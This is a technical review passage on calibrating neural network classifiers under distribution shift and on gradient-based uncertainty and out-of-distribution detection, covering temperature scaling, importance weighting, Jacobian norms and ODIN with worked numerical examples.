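In a newer study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from temperature scaling under shift. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged, trained a linear classifier on top of each for four satellite-image datasets, and fitted its temperature to 400 clean images. They then added synthetic clouds at five levels of severity.

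Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at level 3 and 15% at level 5. At level 3, temperature scaling raised the mean ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite-trained encoders and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the encoders trained on everyday photographs. The classifiers had been well calibrated on clean images, with an ECE of about 4%, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1 and had little effect. The networks in the 2019 comparison were probably more overconfident from the start, which would explain why scaling still helped them on distorted images.

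Lehmann and colleagues also tried ensembles of five linear classifiers on each encoder. These helped somewhat at level 3 but left a large error. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 2.6 points at level 3 but raised it by 2.7 points at level 5. All five classifiers received the same encoder output, so they were less able to disagree than separately trained networks.

Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, but raised the ECE on clean images to about 11%, three times that of the linear classifier. This is the pattern to expect from a method that lowers confidence on all images.

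Good calibration on clean images did not help to pick an encoder for cloudy ones. The correlation between the encoders' ECE rankings on clean and cloudy images was only 0.07 at level 3. Lehmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that the satellite-trained encoders were overconfident because their output changed less when clouds appeared, so the confidence of the classifier on top fell less. One encoder contradicts a simple version of this explanation, because its output was also stable but it was the least overconfident of all.

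### A formula for the right temperature

The correct temperature after a shift has an exact formula for one simple kind of classifier. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, studies networks that classify each node of a graph, such as a paper linked to others by citations, by averaging the features of its neighbours.

With two equally common classes, the logit t of a node is approximately normal, with mean m for one class, −m for the other, and variance s² for both. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the first class given t are

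[(t + m)² − (t − m)²] / (2s²) = (2m/s²) · t = κt

For a positive logit t, the classifier's confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), but it is right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−κt)). It is calibrated if κ = 1, overconfident if κ < 1 and underconfident if κ > 1. The correct temperature is 1/κ. The blurred images of the running example fit the same formula. After scaling with T = 1.82, the logit gap is 2.197, but the accuracy corresponds to a gap of 0.847, so κ = 0.386. The scaled logits therefore need a further temperature of 2.59, which makes the total temperature for the original logits 1.82 × 2.59 ≈ 4.72.

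In Bahi's model, extra noise in the features raises s² and leaves m unchanged, so it always causes overconfidence. A change in the links can push confidence either way. Let h be the share of links that join nodes of the same class, and ρ the squared distance of each class mean from the midpoint, divided by the noise variance. If the classifier is calibrated on an old graph with share hₒ and meets a new one with share hₙ, then

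κ = (2hₙ − 1)(1 + 4hₒ(1 − hₒ)ρ) / [(2hₒ − 1)(1 + 4hₙ(1 − hₙ)ρ)]

When ρ = 1 and the share falls from 0.8 to 0.6, κ is 0.28, and answers with 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time. If the share rises to 0.9 instead, κ is 1.61, and answers with that confidence are right 97% of the time. At a share of 0.5, a node's neighbours carry no information about its class, so κ is zero and no finite temperature is correct.

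Bahi tested the idea on five real graphs with added feature noise. A temperature fitted to the original graph lowered the ECE on four but raised it from 14.5% to 20.6% on the fifth. A single temperature fitted with labels from the noisy graph brought the ECE to 2.4% or less on all five. The noise had the same relative strength throughout each graph, which favours a single temperature. If a shift affects some inputs more than others, κ differs between them and one temperature cannot correct them all.

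Without labels, the new accuracy is hard to estimate. Bahi estimated it from the share of answers above a confidence threshold and from how often predictions changed under small perturbations, then chose T so that the average confidence matched the estimate. In one simulation this cut the ECE from 20% to 10%. But on one real graph, the estimated accuracy was 81% while the true accuracy was 38%, and the ECE rose from 8.5% to 43.2%.

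### Far from the training data

A sensor fault, or a measurement entered in the wrong unit, can produce an input far outside the range of the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that many networks built from linear layers and ReLU units approach 100% confidence as inputs move further away. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, u) for an input u.

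Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a ray. The ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. There, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

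α (vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

where vₖ and vⱼ are the weights of the two classes in that region and aₖ and aⱼ are the constants. For almost every x, one class has the largest value of vₖ · x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

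A fixed temperature only postpones the effect. With two classes, 99% confidence requires a logit gap of 4.6 at T = 1, 8.4 at T = 1.82 and 460 at T = 100, and a gap that grows without limit eventually exceeds all three. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This holds for any rule that treats higher confidence as safer, but it is too broad for methods that use the raw logits, because a rule that rejects abnormally large gaps would catch inputs far enough from the training data.

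The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't move outward without limit. It matters more for measurements that have no natural bounds.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where xᵢ is a training input and γ sets how fast the term shrinks with distance. Far from all training inputs, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues note that no similar guarantee was available for ordinary neural networks. For images, they trained networks to give nearly equal probabilities on random noise. Training on the noise images alone still left high confidence on images close to them, so in a second version they searched around each noise image for the variant that got the highest confidence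 and trained on that. This version lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, with a similar test error on the original task.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the analysis to other uncertainty measures and to averages over several ReLU networks, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They let one feature grow and keep the others fixed, as when a single laboratory value is extreme. If every feature affects every logit in the final region of each network, the predicted probabilities settle at fixed values. The entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance between the networks' predictions, and the mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, also settle at fixed values instead of continuing to rise as the input becomes more extreme.

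The uncertainty estimates can still settle at a high level. For two networks in a two-class problem, mutual information is at its maximum if they become certain of opposite classes and zero if they become certain of the same class. The theorem therefore proves only that greater distance eventually stops increasing the uncertainty, not that an ensemble will miss a distant input. On a two-dimensional test problem, Ulmer and Cinà found large regions of constant low uncertainty for most methods, but not for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

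### Recalibrating with unlabelled data

New inputs are usually easy to collect but expensive to label. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that unlabelled inputs are not enough without further assumptions. Suppose all new inputs receive the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must return the same probability q, which is at least 25 percentage points off in one of them. Every remedy that uses no new labels therefore depends on an assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs.

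Importance weighting assumes covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each label for a given input does not. It gives each calibration example x the weight

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the old data)

Under this assumption, the weighted average loss on the old data equals the expected loss on the new data, so minimising it gives the right temperature for the new data.

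Suppose 80% of the calibration images in the running example were sharp, with 95% accuracy, and 20% were blurred, with 70% accuracy. The overall accuracy is 90%, as before. If all new images are blurred, the sharp images get a weight of 0 and the blurred ones a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted accuracy is 70%, and the fit gives T = 4.72. However, only 200 of 1,000 calibration images would contribute to this fit. Weighting could not have helped if no calibration images had been blurred, and it would give the wrong temperature if the new images were blurred more heavily than the calibration images.

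Another common assumption is label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose a classifier of scans is right on 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, always with 90% confidence, and half the calibration patients were ill. At a screening clinic where only 10% are ill, the classifier is still right on 90% of all patients, so the ECE is still zero and the fitted temperature does not change. But only 50% of its "ill" answers are now right, against 98.8% of its "healthy" answers. A single temperature cannot correct both, because the confidence of the "ill" answers needs to fall while that of the "healthy" answers needs to rise. A user who knows or can estimate the new class proportions can correct the probabilities by multiplying each one by the ratio of its class's new share to its old share, then dividing by the total.

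Afrin and Shihab tested both approaches on language-model judges, which output a probability that another model's answer is correct. Their main experiment used eight judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarising. They fitted each correction on 24 questions from one task and tested it on 24 from another, giving 448 combinations of judge, fitting task and test task. Some methods also used 16 separate questions from the test task, with or without labels. The table shows the average change in the Brier score, where negative is better, and the share of combinations in which the correction made the score worse.

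| Method | Used from the new task | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from the old task | nothing | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | nothing | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from all other tasks | nothing | −0.163 | 17% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | unlabelled questions | −0.052 | 34% |
| Label-shift correction | unlabelled scores | +0.023 | 49% |
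| Temperature from the new task | 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from the new task | 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Importance weighting changed almost nothing. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly, so the old task contained hardly any examples that resembled the new one. The weights, which the researchers capped to avoid extreme values, were nearly equal. The method worked in a simulation with enough overlap, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. The label-shift correction also helped in a simulation where only the class proportions changed, but real changes of task did not fit that assumption.

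A temperature fitted on sixteen labels from the new task gave the best average Brier score, 0.243, but the old-task temperature gave 0.267, a small difference given the number of judges and tasks tested. The judges' original scores were also so poor, with an average Brier score of 0.414, that any reduction in confidence helped. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so even the best correction barely beat it.

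Reusing a correction from the old task offered less benefit and more risk when the judges were better. For four newer models, Platt scaling fitted on the old task worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved it by 0.118. Afrin and Shihab also show that a change in accuracy alone is a weak guide to whether a correction will transfer, because two new tasks can have the same accuracy and the same distribution of scores while one is perfectly calibrated and the other is off by 50 points.

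### Preparing for shift in advance

If no data from the new source exist yet, a developer can fit the temperature to a calibration set that includes artificially distorted inputs. This requires a good guess at both the type and the strength of the coming shift. In the running example, the classifier is 90% accurate on sharp images and 70% accurate on blurred ones. If the calibration set contains half of each, the fit gives T = 2.89 and a confidence of 80%, which is 10 points too low if the new images are sharp and 10 points too high if they are blurred.

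Training on distorted images carries a similar risk. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AugMix, which trains a network on images altered by random mixtures of distortions. AugMix cut the ECE on distorted CIFAR-10 images from 23.5% to 11.0%. On tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, it raised the ECE from 12.2% to 17.0% and lowered accuracy from 87% to 71%.

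Another option is to train for calibration directly. ECE is hard to use as a training loss because a small change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin, so the optimiser gets no useful signal about the bins. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues let each prediction belong partly to several bins, with more weight on the nearest ones, so that the error changes smoothly. On distorted CIFAR images, networks trained for calibration had a lower ECE than networks trained in the ordinary way and then temperature-scaled. No single loss was best everywhere, and the paper's own losses were best on undistorted images but not on distorted CIFAR images. This training needs no data from the new source, but it assumes that calibration learned on the training data carries over to that source.

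Zhang and colleagues assume, more specifically, that shifts mainly alter fine detail such as texture and noise. Their method removes fine detail from some training images so that the network relies more on shapes. This can make the network underconfident on ordinary images, so the method also computes the gradient of a calibration loss on the unfiltered images. If a training step would increase that loss, the method removes the part of the step that causes the increase. The table gives the ECE on shifted data, with and without a temperature fitted after training.

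| Shifted data | Ordinary training | With temperature | Zhang and colleagues' method | With temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted CIFAR-10 | 23.5% | 17.2% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Distorted CIFAR-100 | 41.2% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Distorted Tiny-ImageNet | 25.8% | 36.2% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Office-Home (new visual style) | 36.5% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 13.9% |

On distorted Tiny-ImageNet, temperature scaling increased the ordinary network's ECE. The increase was larger for a network trained with a version of focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Its ECE rose from 15.4% to 47.6%. Its accuracy was only 22%, so lower confidence could not have produced so large an error. The fitted temperature must have been below 1, which raised confidence.

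Office-Home, where the new images differ in visual style, is a harder test of the assumption about fine detail. A temperature fitted after ordinary training did better there than Zhang and colleagues' method without a fitted temperature, and combining the two lowered the ECE by only about one more point.

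## Input-gradient sensitivity: how far the output moves when the input moves

Computing input-gradient sensitivity requires only the trained network and the input, not the labelled data needed to fit a temperature. The method assumes that small changes to the input should have little effect on a reliable prediction, so it treats a large gradient as a sign that the prediction may be unreliable.

### The gradient and the Jacobian norm

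The input gradient of an output f is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the d components of the input:

∇f = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

For a 32 × 32 colour photograph, the input gradient has 3,072 components, one for each colour value. If the probability of "cat" has a derivative of 0.3 with respect to one of these values, raising that value by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.003.

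A classifier with K classes has K probabilities, each with its own gradient. Stacked as rows, these gradients form the Jacobian J, a K × d table with entries Jₖᵢ = ∂pₖ/∂xᵢ. The Jacobian norm (in full, the Frobenius norm) combines all the entries into one number:

‖J‖ = √( Σₖ Σᵢ Jₖᵢ² )

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, also computes these gradients. A forward pass computes the output and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from one output back to the input, and yields all the derivatives of that output at once, so the gradient of the predicted class's probability takes one backward pass. Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *RAT* that the derivatives of all K classes take K passes. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes and therefore needs 1,000 passes.

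An estimate that takes less computation multiplies J by random vectors v with independent standard normal components. The average of ‖Jv‖² equals ‖J‖², and standard software computes Jv without building the whole Jacobian. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses such products to measure how strongly a network amplifies input noise.

### Propagating input noise to the output

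Suppose a sensor adds a small random error δ to the input, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. To first order,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f · δ

The variance of the output is the average of (∇f · δ)², which gives the error-propagation formula familiar from physics:

Var(f) ≈ ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f

If the errors in all components are independent and have the same variance σ², this reduces to σ²‖∇f‖². Summing the variances of all K probabilities gives σ²‖J‖². Novak, Bahri and colleagues derive this result in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) to justify the Jacobian norm as a measure of average sensitivity.

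If a probability has the gradient (0.3, −0.4) with respect to a two-component input, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each component give the probability a standard deviation of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If a single cause, such as a change in brightness, shifts both components by the same amount, the two effects largely cancel and the standard deviation is only 1 percentage point. The gradient norm is 0.5 in both cases, so multiplying it by the errors' standard deviation gives the right answer only when the errors are independent and have equal standard deviations. The norm also depends on units, because measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres divides the derivative with respect to that length by 100.

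### Input noise is not a lack of data

The formula contains the trained network and the input noise but nothing about the amount of training data. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, show what is missing by letting both the input and the weights θ vary. If the two vary independently, the covariance of the output is approximately

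J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ

Here J_x and J_θ contain the derivatives with respect to the input and the weights, and Σ_x and Σ_θ are the covariances of the input and the weights. The input gradient supplies only the left-hand term. Uncertainty from too little training data belongs to the right-hand term, which needs Σ_θ. Adams and Venturi estimate Σ_θ from weights saved over many rounds of training. A single finished network does not contain that information.

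For example, suppose a classifier has one input x, one weight w and a logit gap of wx, with w = 2, x = 10 and input noise of standard deviation 0.1. The input noise contributes w² × 0.1² = 0.04 to the variance of the gap. Uncertainty in the weight contributes 10² × 0.5² = 25 if a small training set leaves w uncertain by 0.5, but only 10² × 0.01² = 0.01 if a large training set reduces that uncertainty to 0.01. The input-gradient estimate is 0.04 in both cases because it includes only the input noise.

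Some researchers nevertheless treat input sensitivity as evidence about the weights. Noise that changes a layer's input from h to h + Δh has the same effect on that layer's output as adding WΔhhᵀ/‖h‖² to its weight matrix W. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, use a weight change of this kind to argue that stability under input noise indicates stability under weight changes. *CUPID* (2026) also links input perturbations to equivalent weight changes, and treats sensitivity as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

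The equivalence holds, but it does not show how plausible the weight change is. In the one-weight example, an input error of 0.1 has the same effect as changing w by 0.02. This weight change is 0.04 standard deviations after training on the small dataset, but 2 standard deviations after training on the large one.

Error propagation can estimate epistemic uncertainty if the noise represents uncertainty about the network. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) applies the formula to noise injected inside the network, such as dropout. This method needs a network trained with such noise, but the input gradient can be computed for any differentiable classifier.

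### Why the score largely repeats the confidence

With two classes and a logit gap g, the probability of the predicted class is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). Its derivative with respect to the gap is

dp/dg = exp(−g) / (1 + exp(−g))² = p(1 − p)

By the chain rule, the input gradient is therefore

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇g

The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the confidence, and it shrinks rapidly as the confidence approaches 100%.

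| Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0177 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 |

If the gap is equally steep at all inputs, ranking them by the gradient norm exactly reverses their ranking by confidence, and the two scores have the same AUROC. In practice the steepness varies, but it has to vary a lot to change the order. For an input with a gap of 8 to score higher than one with a gap of 4, its gap must be more than 53 times as steep. The score is smallest where the classifier is most sure, and the formula has no term for whether the classifier is right. In the running example, right and wrong answers all have a gap of 4, so they have the same factor, 0.0177.

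Temperature scaling changes the factor to p(1 − p)/T, where p is now the scaled probability. At T = 1.82, the factor is 0.049 for a gap of 4 and 0.00075 for a gap of 12. Scaling therefore makes the relative differences between scores much smaller, but it doesn't change their ranking if the gaps are equally steep.

Novak and colleagues derive a version for K classes. Let one class have probability p, let the others share the rest equally, and let M be the average squared length of a logit's gradient. If these gradients have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to each other, then

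‖J‖ ≈ √M · (1 − p) · √(K²p² + K − 2) / (K − 1)

For ten classes this gives 0.32√M at a confidence of 50%, 0.10√M at 90%, 0.011√M at 99% and 0.0012√M at 99.9%.

High confidence does not guarantee that the logits are stable. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a wide margin and a low loss at a point while its output changes very steeply nearby. The gradient of the probability can fail to reveal this, as an example with two one-component inputs shows. The example assumes that the gap changes linearly and that the input noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

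| Input | Gap | Slope of the gap | Gradient of the probability | Distance to the other class | Chance that noise changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.0177 | 4 | almost 0 |
| B | 12 | 100 | 0.0006 | 0.12 | 11.5% |

The gradient of the probability is 29 times larger at A than at B, yet only B is at risk from the noise. The probability is almost flat at B but drops sharply a short distance away. The first-order formula therefore estimates the effect of input noise poorly here, even though that is what it is meant to measure.

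Taking the gradient of a raw logit removes the factor p(1 − p). *GAUGE* (2026), which measures how much each piece of the input contributes to a classification, uses the predicted class's logit for this reason. But removing the factor can discard information that is useful for judging reliability. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities, which suggests that the probability Jacobian did well partly because it contains the model's confidence.

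### The 2018 experiments

Novak and colleagues studied thousands of fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They varied the width, depth, optimiser and other settings, and in most experiments kept only networks that classified every training image correctly.

One experiment measured the Jacobian norm along closed paths through the space of handwritten-digit images. The norm dropped sharply wherever a path passed through a training image and stayed roughly level along random paths far from the data. This appears to support using sensitivity to detect unfamiliar inputs, but part of the contrast probably reflects confidence, because a path between a 3 and a 7 must also cross the class boundary, where confidence is low and the factor p(1 − p) is large.

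The random paths were also about as far from the origin as the training images. Farther out, confidence tends to rise along a ray from the origin, and the gradient of the probability shrinks. The networks in this study had no constant terms, so for those with ReLU units, doubling an input doubles the logits and leaves their gradients unchanged. If the logit gap rises from 4 to 8, the gradient of the probability becomes 53 times smaller, and the more distant input appears less uncertain. The pattern near the data doesn't always hold either. Liang and colleagues, using a very high temperature, found larger gradients on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

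Novak and colleagues found that networks with a lower average Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, on all four image datasets they used. Training on correct instead of random labels, adding shifted and flipped images, using ReLU units and training on small batches all reduced both quantities. These comparisons can help a developer choose between networks, but they average over a whole test set, so they do not show that the norm separates right from wrong answers within one network.

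Novak and colleagues plotted the norm against the loss for 1,000 individual test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

The two-class formula explains both findings. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, where the two classes are equally likely, and falls as the loss moves away from that value in either direction. A correct answer with a logit gap of 4 has a loss of 0.018 and a wrong answer with the same gap has a loss of 4.02, but the factor is 0.0177 for both. A threshold on the gradient norm can therefore catch low-confidence errors, which the confidence also reveals, but it accepts high-confidence errors.

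### Features that the classifier ignores

An input can be highly unusual in a way that doesn't affect the output. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, describe inputs with two features, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random flips, so the best classifier ignores x₂.

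Suppose a two-class classifier learns a logit gap of 2x₁. At the ordinary input (1, 0), its confidence is 88% and the gradient of that confidence is (0.21, 0). The confidence and gradient are the same at (1, 1000), which lies a thousand standard deviations from the training data. Any score computed from this classifier's output or input gradient is therefore the same for both inputs.

Whether the classifier should respond to the difference depends on what x₂ represents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues remark that an extreme value in a patient's medical data deserves attention, while the surface temperature of a distant planet is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The labels do not distinguish the two cases, because ignoring x₂ gives the highest accuracy in both.

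In a deep network, this loss of information can happen gradually. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a version of the experiment with a small trained network, in which a change in the irrelevant feature became hard to detect in the later layers. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input, preserved the change up to the second-to-last layer when the limit was tight, but only in earlier layers when it was looser.

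Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network that measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest class centre. To try to prevent the loss of sensitivity, they penalised input gradients both above and below a target size. In a two-dimensional test, penalising only large gradients gave much worse uncertainty estimates, since it allowed the network to ignore changes in the input. They call their explanation for the two-sided penalty speculative, because the penalty does not force the network to respond in directions perpendicular to the gradient. They also warn that making a network respond to irrelevant features can make accurate classification harder.

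The two uses of sensitivity therefore conflict. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a network that responds to unusual features, even those irrelevant to the label. Under the input-gradient score, a weak response counts as a sign of safety, so a network that ignores those features rates better.

### Recent tests

Yan and Weng tested the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, measured by the largest change to any pixel. With two classes, this distance is, to first order, the logit gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gap's derivatives with respect to the pixels. This formula uses the gradient without the factor p(1 − p), and it would correctly rank input B in the table above as less stable than input A. The next table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones in the same trained networks.

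| Data and network | Confidence | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.8% | 84.7% |

The distance did better only on CIFAR-10, even though Yan and Weng had trained these networks to place correct answers further from the boundary than wrong ones. With ordinary training, it still did better for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, at 92.6% against 89.8%. When they considered only high-confidence answers, every score they tested became less accurate, but the distance's accuracy fell the least.

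Reducing a network's sensitivity did not make its errors easier to find. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to raise the loss, increased the median distance nearly fourfold for correct answers and threefold for wrong ones. The AUROC barely changed, from 82.9% to 82.5%.

Other tests change the input by more than a derivative describes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proposes a score based on whether the predicted class stays the same under such changes and how much the confidence moves. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) included agreement between predictions on altered copies of an image in a study of two networks at three hospital sites. For findings that the networks reported as present, the logit's distance from the decision threshold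 was the best single error detector in five of the six combinations of network and site. Agreement was slightly better in the sixth, with an AUROC of 61.6% against 60.7%.

That study mainly examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer. One of the three types tested, Grad-CAM, uses gradients with respect to a late layer instead of the input. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the confidence-based detector never raised the AUROC by more than about one point.

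For one network, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer errors at the hospitals in Hanoi. A detector fitted at the original hospital therefore performed 2.3 points worse in Hanoi when it included the maps. Chapagai and colleagues note that in networks that average their last feature maps before classifying, this kind of map only spreads the class score over the image, so it is not independent evidence about the answer.

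Liew and colleagues study wrong answers that a language model gives with high confidence and that stay stable when noise changes the numerical representation of the prompt. Because these errors are stable by definition, the sensitivity of the output probabilities cannot separate them from well-known facts. They instead compare gradients with respect to the weights, with and without the noise. On questions where a model's sampled answers agreed, their score reached an AUROC of 70% to 78%.

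The results depended heavily on which layer the gradients came from. Across all questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, gradients from the last main block of Llama-2-7B gave an AUROC of 69%, while gradients from the output layer gave 51%. The paper attributes the output layer's failure to saturated probabilities, the same effect that makes p(1 − p) approach zero.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, also differentiate with respect to the weights. They assume that all weights are equally and independently uncertain, which makes the squared gradient norm an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty as p(1 − p), averaged over the tokens of an answer. On TriviaQA, p(1 − p) separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 60%, compared with 52% for the squared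 gradient norm and 61% for the two combined.

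## Detectors that use gradients, and whether the gradient is needed

ODIN, a well-known detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, treats a large input gradient as a sign that the input is familiar, although a large gradient can also be a warning that a prediction is unstable. Liang and colleagues designed ODIN to detect OOD inputs better than the plain confidence does, without retraining the classifier. Later detectors use gradients with respect to the network's weights. The best known of these is GradNorm, but a short calculation gives the same score without any gradient.

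### ODIN step by step

ODIN gives each image a score in four steps.

1. Run the image x through the network and divide the logits by a large temperature T, often 1,000, before the softmax. Let S(x) be the largest resulting probability.
2. Use a backward pass to find the gradient of log S(x) with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises log S(x): x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x)).
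4. Run the altered image x̃ through the network at the same T, and accept the original as familiar if S(x̃) is above a threshold.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The classifier's answer still comes from the unaltered image, so its accuracy does not change. Liang and colleagues adapted the third step from an adversarial attack that changes pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN instead raises the probability of the class the network predicts, so it needs no label. The largest ε they tried was 0.004, which is about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

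### What a very large temperature measures

Let Δₖ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class k. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by its largest exponential gives

S = 1 / Σₖ exp(−Δₖ/T)

When T is large, every exponent is small, and exp(−u) ≈ 1 − u + u²/2. With K classes,

S ≈ 1 / [ K − (1/T) Σₖ Δₖ + (1/(2T²)) Σₖ Δₖ² ]

Let U₁ be the mean gap between the top logit and the other K − 1 logits, and U₂ the mean squared gap. The score rises with U₁ − U₂/(2T). At T = 1,000 the second term is usually tiny, so the ranking mostly depends on U₁. Since U₁ is K/(K − 1) times the difference between the top logit and the mean of all the logits, a detector could get almost the same ranking by subtracting the mean logit from the top logit, without using a temperature.

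The confidence at T = 1 depends mainly on the classes with the next-highest logits after the predicted class. The two can disagree, as an example with ten classes shows.

| Image | Logits | U₁ | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 10 for dog, 9 for cat, 0 for eight others | 9 | 73.1% | 10.08% |
| Unfamiliar object | 10 for one class, 6 for nine others | 4 | 85.8% | 10.04% |

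Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in a CIFAR-10 classifier. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the top, but those for vehicles were far below. For an unfamiliar image, the lower logits were closer together. Raising T to about 100 improved detection on CIFAR-10, and raising it further made little difference, as the formula predicts.

Scores so close to 10% don't measure the chance of a correct answer, so this use of temperature is unrelated to calibration.

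### What the input step adds

Each pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its own derivative's sign, so it raises log S by about ε times the size of that derivative. Adding up the pixels gives the first-order expansion

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε ‖∇ log S(x)‖₁

where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If an input has two components and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), a step with ε = 0.01 changes the components by +0.01 and −0.01 and raises log S by 0.007.

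ODIN's score is therefore the high-temperature score plus a term proportional to the size of the gradient. This term improves detection if familiar images have larger gradients, and Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images did have larger gradients than most of the OOD images. A large ε made detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation no longer holds.

A difference in the gradients used may explain why this finding seems to contradict the experiments of Novak and colleagues, in which networks were less sensitive near their training data. They measured the gradient of the probabilities at T = 1, while ODIN uses the gradient of the log-probability at T = 1,000. With two classes and a logit gap g, the first is p(1 − p)∇g and the second is (1 − p)∇g/T, where p is the probability at the temperature in use. At T = 1,000, p is close to 50% for any ordinary gap, so the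 second gradient depends almost entirely on how steeply the gap changes with the input.

| Input | Gap | Slope of the gap | Gradient of p at T = 1 | Gradient of log p at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.0005 |

The familiar input has the smaller gradient by the first measure but the larger by the second. Liang and colleagues also found larger gradients on familiar images at T = 1, but only among images with equal softmax scores. With two classes, equal scores mean equal factors of 1 − p, so their comparison is also between slopes.

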